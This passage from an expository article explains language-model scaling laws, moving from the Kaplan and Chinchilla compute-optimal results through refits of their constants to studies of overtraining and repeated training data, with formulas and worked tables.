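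The team listed many caveats. They had no theory for any of the laws, so they could not tell where to trust them. (Researchers have since proposed several. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), for example, starts from the hypothesis that the unpredictability of the next token falls as a power law of the amount of preceding text.) The team had not explored small datasets thoroughly or varied dropout with model and data size, and better settings there could have changed the results. Their compute estimate left out operations that depend on context length. They had tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, but had not tried higher rates for runs that stop early, and they may have missed other settings that matter.

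These reservations about the training recipe cast more doubt on the exponents than on the existence of a smooth curve. *(Mis)Fitting* argues more generally that the choice of equation, training setup and optimization method can each change a fitted law and the conclusions researchers draw from it.

### GPT-3 and the longer curve

OpenAI soon tested the compute law well outside the range of the original experiments. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest is known as GPT-3. OpenAI added six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters, and plotted the loss of all fourteen throughout training against the compute used so far. The lowest loss reached with each amount of compute continued to follow a power law for two more orders of magnitude, with "only a slight (if any) departure".

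By the 6*ND* rule, training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, or 3,600 petaflop/s-days. That is about a third of the way to the crossing the earlier team had estimated, though given their margin of error, GPT-3 could already have passed it. The curve showed no clear sign that the power law had ended.

Because the line is so shallow, a departure barely visible on the chart can represent a lot of wasted computation. With an exponent of 0.050, a model whose loss is 2 percent above the line does only as well as a model on the line trained with a third less compute.

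The test also used different training text from the experiments behind the 2020 laws. Filtered Common Crawl pages made up 60 percent of GPT-3's training mixture. The models went through most of the text less than once, but through Wikipedia 3.4 times and WebText2 2.9 times. Their context length was 2,048 tokens, twice as long as before. The slope was nearly the same despite these changes, which is evidence that it doesn't depend on one collection of text.

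Later work with other training recipes has found similar curves. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained ordinary next-token predictors of various sizes at a series of compute budgets and found that the best loss at each budget again followed an approximate power law.

The GPT-3 runs could not test how the loss depends on data, because all eight models, though different in size, processed the same number of tokens. By the rule of 5,000 × *N*^0.74, a model with 175 billion parameters needs about a trillion tokens to avoid a penalty, more than three times what GPT-3 processed.

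### A floor under the loss

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, asked whether the same laws hold for material other than text. They trained transformers to predict images pixel by pixel, as well as video, pictures with captions, and the answers to mathematics problems. In these domains a pure power law did not fit, and the team added a constant:

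*L* = *L*∞ + (*x*₀ / *x*)^*α*,

where *x* is model size or compute. The constant *L*∞ is the irreducible loss. What remains is the reducible loss, an estimate of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

The constant term makes a large difference for images of 16 by 16 pixels, where the fitted loss is 2.64 + (*C* / 1.6 × 10⁻⁸)^(−0.16), with compute again in petaflop/s-days. Raising the compute from 0.01 to 1 lowers the total loss by about 2 percent, from 2.76 to 2.70, but lowers the reducible loss, the part above 2.64, by 52 percent. On logarithmic axes, the total loss flattens as compute grows, while the reducible loss follows a straight line.

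Larger models still learned something useful even though the loss flattened. When the team took models trained on 32-by-32 images and trained them further to classify pictures, the error rate kept falling as a power law of model size well past about 10 million parameters, where the pixel-prediction loss had begun to level off. This result is for small images and is only suggestive for text.

For the 16-by-16 images, the team estimated the loss floor once from the compute trend and once from the data trend, and the results agreed well, at 2,023 and 2,013 nats per image. Each mathematics problem has one correct answer, so the true floor there is zero. Yet on a test set harder than the training problems, the fits gave a floor of 0.28 by model size and 0.14 by compute. A fitted floor can evidently include whatever the model does not learn from training, along with true unpredictability.

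The team fitted no constant for language because they could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy of text, even with results from the largest GPT-3 models. Their fit to those results is a pure power law in compute with an exponent of 0.048, compared with 0.050 in the earlier experiments, so cutting the loss by 10 percent takes about 9 times the compute instead of 8.2 times.

As with the 2017 fit, omitting a constant for irreducible loss affects any forecast. Suppose the loss is 2.0 and 1.0 of it is irreducible (an invented figure). To match the measured slope at that point, the reducible part would have to fall with an exponent of 0.096, about the same as for 32-by-32 images. Reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.5 would then take about 1,400 times the compute, compared with 400 times under the pure power law. Reducing it from 2.0 to 1.2 would take 19 million times the compute, compared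 with 42,000 times.

Henighan and colleagues found that the compute and data laws cross for images too. They pointed out that two straight lines with different slopes must meet somewhere, so at least one of the fitted trends has to fail by then. They hypothesized, but had not tested, that small models learn inefficiently and gain from seeing the same text or pictures again, while larger models learn more from a single pass. Eventually a second pass would add nothing, and the loss would then follow the shallower data law. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *The Scaling “Inconsistency”: OpenAI’s New Insight*, found the argument persuasive and expected the amount of data to become the limiting factor soon.

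### A straight line through GPT-2 and GPT-3

At the end of 2020, Gao and colleagues measured GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on the Pile, a collection that neither family had trained on as a whole. They had access to four sizes of GPT-2 and to the four versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. To limit the cost, they used a tenth of the test text for most parts of the collection. Through the eight scores they drew the line

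bits per byte = 2.55 − 0.167 × log₁₀ *N*.

The team's phrase "without diminishing returns" meant that this line is straight. Each tenfold increase in size brings the same cut of 0.167 bits per byte. This is more optimistic than a power law, under which each cut is smaller than the last. If the line continued, it would reach zero bits per byte, a perfect score, at about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ parameters, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable.

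The line also depends on guesses about the models' sizes. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the four GPT-3 versions, and the team assumed that they were the four largest models in the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI's *gpt3 model sizes*, a later post from the group that built the Pile, checked this by running the four versions on standard tests and comparing the scores with OpenAI's published ones. Three of the four turned out to resemble much smaller models:

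| Version | Size assumed for the line | Later estimate | Bits per byte on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2.7 billion | 350 million | 0.963 |
| Babbage | 6.7 billion | 1.3 billion | 0.872 |
| Curie | 13 billion | 6.7 billion | 0.798 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.718 |

As EleutherAI said, the match is only suggestive, but an OpenAI index supports it. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, quotes the index as listing Curie at 6.7 billion parameters and Babbage at 1 billion.

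With the later estimates, the cut in bits per byte for each tenfold increase in size shrinks at every step, from 0.16 between Ada and Babbage to 0.10 between Babbage and Curie and 0.06 between Curie and Davinci. Even with the sizes first assumed, the last step brought only 0.07. GPT-2 and GPT-3 also no longer lie on one line. Babbage, at 1.3 billion parameters, scores 17 percent better than the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Because the two models are nearly the same size, the gap must come from the text and the training.

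This may be the bend. By the 2020 size law, going from Curie to Davinci should have lowered the score from 0.80 to about 0.62, but the measured score was 0.72. A data bottleneck could explain part of the shortfall, since the GPT-3 models were all trained on 300 billion tokens. With the data held fixed, the joint formula gives about 0.66 for Davinci, though this applies it well beyond the range it was fitted to. The rest of the shortfall could come from a floor on the score, from unfinished training of the largest model, or from the Pile's unfamiliar kinds of text, such as program code and scientific papers.

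Within a family, the larger model predicts unfamiliar text better, up to 175 billion parameters. But the four models were all trained on the same amount of data, so comparing them cannot establish whether the scaling curve bends or a shortage of data limits the larger models. Separating these explanations requires runs at that scale that also vary the amount of data.

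## How fast model size and data should grow together

A developer with more compute can train a bigger model, use more text, or do some of each. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew with compute *C* as *C*^0.73, and the amount of text only as *C*^0.27. By that estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. In their runs, larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens, so it was more efficient to build a very large model and stop training well before its loss leveled off.

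The big models of the next two years followed this pattern, growing while the training text stayed at about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, which had trained one of these models, measured the best split again in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found instead that size and data should grow at the same rate. The last column below gives the amount of text they recommend for a model of about each size.

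| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Recommended tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.7 trillion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.9 trillion |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | about 11 trillion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | about 1.5 trillion |

Chinchilla is the model DeepMind built to test the new advice, and its name has stuck to the whole study.

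### Four hundred runs and three ways to read them

The team trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. No run made a full pass through the dataset, so overfitting did not affect the results. They estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways.

In the *envelope* method, the team trained models of several sizes, each for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. They plotted the loss of every run against the compute it had used so far. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size, *N*, and the number of tokens it had processed, *D*. Power laws fitted to these points gave *N* ∝ *C*^0.50 and *D* ∝ *C*^0.50, where *C* is compute.

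The *fixed-budget* method uses nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. For each budget, the team trained models of many sizes, giving each one as many tokens as the budget allowed. Final loss first falls and then rises with model size, because small models are size-limited and large ones are data-limited. The team fitted a parabola to each of these curves and took its lowest point as the best size. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.49, and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.51. The same method gave size exponents of 0.50 on a collection of filtered web pages and 0.53 on a collection of program code.

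The *formula* method fits one equation to the final losses of all the runs:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*.

*E* is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. The size term, *A* / *N*^*α*, is the penalty for having only *N* parameters, and the data term, *B* / *D*^*β*, is the penalty for training on only *D* tokens. The 2020 joint formula combined its two shortages inside a bracket and had no floor. Here the pieces simply add up. The fit gave

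*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28.

This method gave exponents of 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data. It is the most useful of the three because, as Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* points out, it predicts the loss for any combination of size and data. The envelope and fixed-budget methods apply only to models whose compute is split optimally between the two.

### Deriving the best split

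The formula leads to the compute-optimal split in a few lines. With a budget *C* = 6*ND*, choosing *N* fixes *D* at *C* / 6*N*, and the loss becomes

*L* = *E* + *A* × *N*^(−*α*) + *B* × (6*N* / *C*)^*β*.

A larger *N* shrinks the size term and raises the data term, because the same budget now pays for less text. The loss is lowest where a small change in *N* lowers one term by exactly as much as it raises the other. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

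*α* × (size term) = *β* × (data term),

and solving it for *N* and *D* gives

*N* = *G* × (*C*/6)^(*β*/(*α*+*β*)) and *D* = (1/*G*) × (*C*/6)^(*α*/(*α*+*β*)), where *G* = (*αA* / *βB*)^(1/(*α*+*β*)).

If the exponents for model size and data were equal, both quantities would grow as the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter would stay constant. If the exponents differ, the quantity with the smaller one should grow faster because its penalty shrinks more slowly. That quantity is data in DeepMind's fit, so the recommended number of tokens per parameter rises by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute.

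The familiar rule of 20 tokens per parameter therefore comes from the other two methods, which recommend 21 and 26 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters. The formula method recommends 94 trillion.

### Ten times the compute

Chinchilla and Gopher each took roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. Here is the best use of that budget and of one ten times as large, according to the published formula:

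| | 6 × 10²³ operations | 6 × 10²⁴ operations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 billion | 93 billion | 2.8 times |
| Tokens | 3.0 trillion | 10.8 trillion | 3.5 times |
| Size term | 0.108 | 0.076 | −0.032 |
| Data term | 0.131 | 0.092 | −0.039 |
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.690 | 0 |
| Loss | 1.929 | 1.858 | −0.071 |

(The team's own figure for the best size at Gopher's budget was 40 billion parameters. The gap comes mostly from the rounding of the published constants, an early hint of how sensitive the formula is.)

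Any tenfold increase in *C* along the best path shrinks both terms by 30 percent, because each is proportional to *C* to the power −*αβ*/(*α*+*β*), or −0.154. The total loss falls by only 3.7 percent between these two budgets, because the floor makes up 88 percent of it at the smaller and 91 percent at the larger.

Compared with the 2020 laws, the formula makes returns look better for the reducible loss but worse for the total loss. The reducible loss falls with compute at three times the 0.050 exponent of the 2020 compute law. But a 10 percent cut in the total loss, which took 8.2 times the compute under that law, would take about 44,000 times the compute starting from 6 × 10²³ FLOPs.

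The floor also produces the slight bend that Ord noticed. Under the formula, the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes shrinks from 0.070 at the smallest budget in the experiments to 0.019 at Chinchilla's budget. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a blog post that rewrites the formula in terms of compute alone, notes the same flattening toward 1.69.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

For its test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a quarter of Gopher's parameters on more than four times as much text. The formula predicts losses of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, a gap of about 3 percent. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's 7.75, a 4 percent difference in loss. Chinchilla's bits per byte were also 3 to 16 percent lower on all 19 parts of the Pile that the team reports. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects,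 Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent.

Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on the exam results than on the perplexities, since Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include the test passages. The comparison is also weaker because Chinchilla used a newer optimizer, kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training and had a slightly different tokenizer. When the team tried the optimizer and precision changes on a model with 680 million parameters, the loss clearly improved with no change in size or data, so some of Chinchilla's lead must come from those changes. DeepMind trained each large model only once and trained no comparable model at an intermediate scale.

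A cleaner test at a much smaller scale supports the same conclusion. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the 2020 advice gives a model size of 4.7 billion parameters and the envelope method gives 2.9 billion. The team trained a model close to each size, with the same settings and proportions, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

These results may help explain the bend seen in the GPT-3 family. If every model in a series trains on 300 billion tokens, the formula's data term stays at 0.25, and the loss falls from 2.30 at 1 billion parameters to 2.10 at 10 billion and 2.02 at 100 billion. The first tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by 8 percent and the second by 4 percent. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the loss curve bends even though the underlying terms are exact power laws.

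The formula predicts a 6 percent cut from Curie to Davinci, compared with the 10 percent measured on the Pile. The comparison is rough because the formula is based on different text, but training both models on the same number of tokens, 300 billion, is more than enough to explain why Davinci fell short of the 2020 size law.

Gopher, at the far end of such a series, departs furthest from a power law in model size because it was undertrained. The bottleneck was its number of training tokens. The formula predicts that the 5.9 trillion tokens recommended for its size would have lowered its loss from 1.99 to 1.85. A well-proportioned model could have matched Gopher with about a quarter of the compute. Chinchilla's results provide experimental support for the undertraining explanation.

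Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in the relation between compute and the best model size, which they left unexplained. When they fitted the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their runs separately, they got three different lines. The trend suggests that the best model size at very large budgets is even smaller than their rule recommends.

### Why the two studies disagreed

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73, where *C* is training compute, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found *C*^0.50 for the same kind of network and task. If compute increases a thousandfold, the first rule makes the model about 155 times as large and the second about 32 times.

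Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from the 2020 results to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and a model does best when the decline ends at about the same time as training. Nearly every run in the 2020 study followed one schedule, planned for 131 billion tokens. After 10 billion tokens, such a run has a higher loss than a run planned for 10 billion tokens from the start, which makes short runs look worse than they are. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25 percent too long clearly hurts performance.

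In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the disagreement between the two earlier studies to the vocabulary table, which the 2020 team had left out of its parameter count. The omission hardly matters in large models but matters a lot in small ones. One of the 2020 team's smallest models, with two layers and a width of 128, had 0.4 million parameters by the team's count and another 6.4 million in the table. Its 48-layer model had 1.5 billion by the same count and 80 million in the table.

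If the right amount of text is proportional to the full number of parameters, the best model size grows as *C*^0.50, where *C* is compute. Between those two models, the full count grows 228-fold, while the 2020 count, which leaves out the embedding table, grows 3,750-fold. A researcher who used the 2020 count for both size and compute would therefore get an exponent of 0.60. The error is larger for the smallest models, where the embedding table holds most of the parameters. Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with the 2020 count at the small scale of the 2020 runs, and got exponents close to Kaplan's.

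The other study, by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, began by reproducing the 2020 result on two web datasets and then corrected one thing at a time. They found three causes:

- The 2020 estimate of compute left out the last layer, which works out a score for every token in the vocabulary. For the two-layer model above, that layer takes about 16 times as much arithmetic as everything the estimate included.
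- The learning rate rose gradually over the first 3,000 updates of every run. With the 2020 batch size that warmup used 1.6 billion tokens, more than the whole of the training that the 20-to-1 rule would give a model with 70 million parameters.
- The 2020 team did not tune the optimizer separately for each scale.

After these corrections, the exponent agreed closely with DeepMind's. The learning-rate schedule turned out not to be essential, since even a constant learning rate reproduces the 2022 law (*Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, 2026).

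Most of these faults make the best model for a small compute budget seem smaller than it is, because they understate the size or compute of small models or make short training runs look worse than they are. The distortions fade at large budgets, so the fitted exponent for model size against compute is too high, and it increasingly overestimates the best model size as it is extrapolated to the scale of GPT-3.

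An exponent close to Kaplan's can easily reappear, as it did in a 2024 experiment, two years after Chinchilla. In *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained standard transformers with 70 million to 7 billion parameters as a baseline for other designs. They left the vocabulary out of their parameter count and used one fixed schedule, and the best model size grew as *C*^0.71.

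The question reached a wider public in July 2026, when an article on Chinese social media claimed that an OpenAI error had wasted a trillion dollars of compute. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* traces the "bug" claim to a blog post by Diogo Almeida, who worked on language-model optimization at OpenAI at the time. Almeida admitted to missing the problem too and asked for a corrective note on the 2020 paper. The experiments of Porian and colleagues count against the explanation that spread most widely, the learning-rate schedule.

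*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, gives the related explanation that the 2020 team extrapolated from early training instead of from converged runs. This can't be the full explanation, because DeepMind also concluded that the best use of a compute budget is to stop training a large model before it reaches its lowest possible loss.

### How firm is the fitted floor?

There is good evidence that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, but much weaker evidence for the constants in the formula. Of these constants, the floor matters most for any forecast.

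The 2022 paper showed signs of trouble. To gauge uncertainty, the team refitted their data 100 times, each time using a random 80 percent. The middle 80 percent of the size exponents ranged from 0.462 to 0.534 for the fixed-budget method, but only from 0.454 to 0.455 for the formula method, which is implausibly narrow for a fit with five free constants. The fitting procedure also treated many of the small runs as outliers, and the team reported that a setting that discounted outliers less made the formula predict large runs badly.

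Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of DeepMind's data and fitted the formula again. Intervals that narrow, they calculated, would take more than 600,000 training runs. Their own fit describes the same experiments with quite different constants:

*L* = 1.817 + 482.0 / *N*^0.348 + 2,085 / *D*^0.366.

DeepMind's researchers acknowledged a numerical mistake in the original fit, according to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*. Here is the earlier example under both sets of constants:

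| | Published in 2022 | Refitted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model for 6 × 10²³ operations | 33 billion parameters | 74 billion parameters |
| Tokens for that model | 3.0 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 18 |
| Loss at 3 × 10²¹ operations | 2.23 | 2.22 |
| Loss at 6 × 10²³ operations | 1.929 | 1.973 |
| Loss at 6 × 10²⁴ operations | 1.858 | 1.921 |
| Gain from the last tenfold step | 0.071 | 0.053 |
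| Floor as a share of the final loss | 91% | 95% |

With the corrected fit, the formula's optimal model is almost exactly the one DeepMind built. The ratio of data to model size stays nearly constant as compute grows because the two exponents are now close to equal. All three methods now give roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

The experiments don't determine the floor precisely. It is an extrapolation, the loss the curve would approach if it kept its fitted shape forever. Over the tested range, a lower floor with slowly shrinking penalties looks much like a higher floor with quickly shrinking ones. At 3 × 10²¹ operations, the largest budget in the fixed-budget experiments, the two formulas' predicted losses differ by about 0.01, less than the difference Kaplan and colleagues saw between repeated runs of the same model. The lowest losses there are still 0.4 to 0.5 above either floor.

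The published and refitted constants give different results when extrapolated. Under the published constants, cutting the loss at Chinchilla's compute budget by 10 percent takes 44,000 times the compute. Under the refitted ones, no amount of compute is enough, because the target of 1.78 is below the floor of 1.82. Gopher was undertrained, and the refit implies that a well-proportioned model could have matched it with half the compute, rather than the quarter implied by the published constants. Any estimate of how close language models are to the entropy of text, if it rests on a fit of this kind, is uncertain by at least 0.13, the gap between the two floors. That is most of the reducible loss left at Chinchilla's scale under the refitted formula (0.16).

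The floor also depends on the tokenizer and the mixture of text. Kaplan and colleagues' rough estimate of 1.7 is close to DeepMind's 1.69, but the two teams used different text and vocabularies, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.

The fixed-budget method avoids the floor altogether, but it can get the best sizes wrong. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* tested it on simulated losses that followed the formula exactly, with no noise and ideally placed runs. When *α* and *β* were equal, the method recovered the true best sizes. When they differed, it still recovered the exponents for how those sizes grow with budget, but the sizes themselves were wrong. The error arises because the method fits a parabola, which is symmetrical, to a loss curve that is symmetrical only when *α* and *β* are equal. Otherwise, the parabola's lowest point is shifted to one side by the same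 proportion at every budget, which leaves the growth rate correct but makes the estimated number of tokens per parameter wrong.

Small errors of this kind are hard to detect because the loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum. Under the refitted formula, a model twice or half the best size for Chinchilla's budget has a loss only 0.005 higher than the minimum. This difference matters little to a developer, and it is smaller than the noise between runs, so experiments can locate the best size only roughly.

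### Later measurements, and why developers overshoot

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter was still the standard advice in 2026, and *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats it. But the ratio is specific to the text and training recipe DeepMind used. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models, from 100 million parameters into the billions, on 23 versions of a web collection. Each version was cleaned differently, by removing duplicates, filtering out poor pages or having a language model rewrite the text. The cleaning changed the scaling behavior, so a ratio measured on one version need not hold for another. DeepMind had found similar growth rates when it checked web pages and code, which suggests that the rate at which size and data should grow together varies less between datasets than the ratio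 between them.

*(Mis)Fitting* reviewed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that most reported too little detail for anyone to reproduce their fits.

Commercial developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. The 2022 rule minimizes loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of using the model afterward. A company that sells access to a model pays for computation every time someone uses it, and that cost grows with the number of parameters.

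The refitted formula gives only illustrative figures for the trade-off between model size and training data. It was fitted to another company's data, and 15 trillion tokens is 30 times more than the largest run used in the fit.

1. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a little more than Chinchilla. The formula gives it a loss of 2.02.
2. A compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with 1.3 × 10²³ operations, less than a fifth as many. It would have 34 billion parameters and 640 billion training tokens.
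3. Running a model takes about 2*N* operations per token. The small model therefore saves about 5.2 × 10¹⁰ operations on each token it processes for users.
4. The extra training cost 5.9 × 10²³ operations, and the saving pays it back after about 11 trillion tokens.

A service that processes 100 billion tokens a day would break even in under four months. The small model also needs less memory, which the calculation does not include.

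Sardana and colleagues added the computation needed to run the model to the 2022 formula, and found that as demand grows, the best model becomes smaller and is trained for longer. Epoch AI lists their study among those that relied on the faulty 2022 constants. That affects their exact ratios but not the argument, which requires only that the model has many users and that, for a given amount of training computation, loss changes little near the optimal model size.

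Overtraining can lower a model's loss only so far. In the refitted formula, a model with 8 billion parameters has a size term of 0.17, and its loss cannot fall below 1.99 however much text it is trained on. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens brought the data term down to 0.03, so doubling the text again would lower the loss by less than 0.01. Lowering it much further requires more parameters or a better training recipe.

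## Experiments with scarce or repeated data

The compute-optimal rule requires training text to grow as fast as the model, but the supply of public text grows much more slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Developers who run short of fresh text can train on the same text several times, change the training method so that the model learns more from each page, or generate more text with another model.

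### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on parts of C4, a cleaned collection of web text. The runs made between 1 and 1,500 passes over their text. The team shuffled the text after every pass and did not stop runs early, so any overfitting would show in the results.

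One series of runs held compute fixed and varied the share of repeated tokens. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. The gap widened with more repetition, and in runs with 44 passes the loss began to rise partway through training.

To describe this, the team assumed that a model learns a fixed fraction of what a text still has to teach each time it goes through it. Every repeat is then worth a constant fraction of the one before, and adding up the repeats gives

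*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R** × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R**)),

where *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repeats (passes minus one) and *D*′ is the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The constant *R** sets how fast repeats lose their value. The fit put it at 15.4, which gives these values:

| Passes | Effective data, in copies of the corpus | Value of the last pass, against fresh text |
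|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.73 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 0 |

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the 2023 result as showing that repeating training data does negligible harm up to about four passes, gives useful gains up to about 16 and gives none after 40.

### Four passes, or four times the text

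The 2023 formula also discounts parameters. If a model is larger than the compute-optimal size for its unique text (0.051 parameters per token in this fit), the excess parameters lose value in the same way as repeated tokens, with a constant of 5.3. The predicted loss is

*L* = 1.87 + 521 / *N*′^0.353 + 1,488 / *D*′^0.353,

where *N*′ is the effective number of parameters. Here is the calculation for the 8.7-billion-parameter model with four passes over 44.5 billion tokens:

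1. With three repeats, the effective data is 3.73 × 44.5 billion, or 166 billion tokens.
2. The compute-optimal size for 44.5 billion tokens is 2.27 billion parameters. The model is 3.8 times that size, and the discount reduces its 8.7 billion parameters to an effective 7.25 billion.
3. The size term is 0.172, the data term is 0.163, and the loss is 2.205.

| Training text | Tokens processed | Size term | Data term | Loss |
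|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44.5 billion tokens, once | 44.5 billion | 0.172 | 0.259 | 2.301 |
| 44.5 billion tokens, four times | 178 billion | 0.172 | 0.163 | 2.205 |
| 178 billion tokens, once | 178 billion | 0.162 | 0.159 | 2.190 |

(Rounding accounts for a difference of 0.001 in the last row.)

Training on four times as much fresh text lowers the loss by 0.111. Making three more passes over the old text instead takes the same compute and lowers the loss by 0.096, or 87 percent as much. The predicted gap between repeated and fresh text is 0.7 percent, slightly more than the measured 0.5 percent. Most of the predicted gap comes from the discount on parameters, the part of the formula that has proved least reliable.

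### When another pass makes the model worse

Effective data can level off in the 2023 formula, but it can never fall, so the formula has no way to describe a model that gets worse with more passes. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left most such runs out of the fit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept them and added a penalty to the 2022 formula. In its simplest form,

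*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β* + *P* × *R* × *N* / *U*.

In this formula, repeated tokens count in full toward *D*, but each repeat adds a penalty, which is larger for big models and small corpora. In the study's own runs of two or more passes over the data, the formula accounted for 95 percent of the variation in loss, compared with 58 percent for the 2023 formula.

They then used each formula to choose a model for the same text and compute, and trained those models. Their own choices came from a version of the penalty with four fitted constants. The table gives each model's size, number of passes over the text and perplexity.

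| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | 2022 formula | 2023 formula | 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280 million, 12 passes: 25.31 | 500 million, 7 passes: 23.91 | 700 million, 5 passes: 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390 million, 8 passes: 18.95 | 550 million, 6 passes: 18.65 | 700 million, 5 passes: 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million, 10 passes: 20.44 | 950 million, 7 passes: 19.34 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes: 17.73 |

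Between the last two rows, the compute doubles while the text stays the same. The extra compute made the model worse under both older formulas. Under the new formula, it lowered perplexity from 18.48 to 17.73, a 1.4 percent reduction in loss.

The new advice is to spend extra compute on a larger model and make fewer passes over the data, the reverse of the 2023 advice. Lovelace and colleagues traced the conflict to the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had used for single-pass training. Those constants came from DeepMind's runs on C4 and explained only 71 percent of the variation in the Muennighoff team's own single-pass runs. Refitted constants explained 99 percent. With them, the discount on excess parameters nearly vanished, and the 2023 formula also favored larger models. The correction doesn't affect the measured result for four passes, which doesn't depend on the formula.

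The constants probably cannot be estimated precisely. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), repeated runs of the same configuration in the 2023 data typically differ by 0.027 in loss. In three cases, though, they differ by 0.17 to 0.36, which is as large as the typical error of any formula tested on those data.

### Why the safe number of passes varies

Published advice on repetition ranges from "up to four passes is nearly free" to "repetition damages large models". Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that most of the conflict disappears once the studies are put on the same footing. They compared repeated runs with fresh-text runs of equal compute and found that the extra loss, in bits per byte, is about

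0.0203 × *z*^1.07, where *z* = *R* × *N* / *U*.

This is nearly the same combination of repeats, parameters and unique tokens as in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. For a model that processes 20 tokens per parameter, four passes give *z* = 0.6 and an extra loss of 0.012. Sixteen passes give *z* = 12 and an extra loss of 0.29, which is larger than the difference of about 0.25 between GPT-3's smallest and largest versions on the Pile. The 2023 figure of 16 passes is therefore not a safe default for a model near the compute-optimal ratio.

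On a fixed corpus of a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong increased the corpus in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 for web text. This is consistent with *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), which made 100 passes over corpora of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens and found that larger corpora could be repeated more times before the gains ran out.

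With a fixed corpus, a larger model can therefore raise the loss, whereas in the 2022 formula a larger model at worst stops improving. For half a billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. Within the range they tested, using more compute to enlarge the model or add passes raises the loss.

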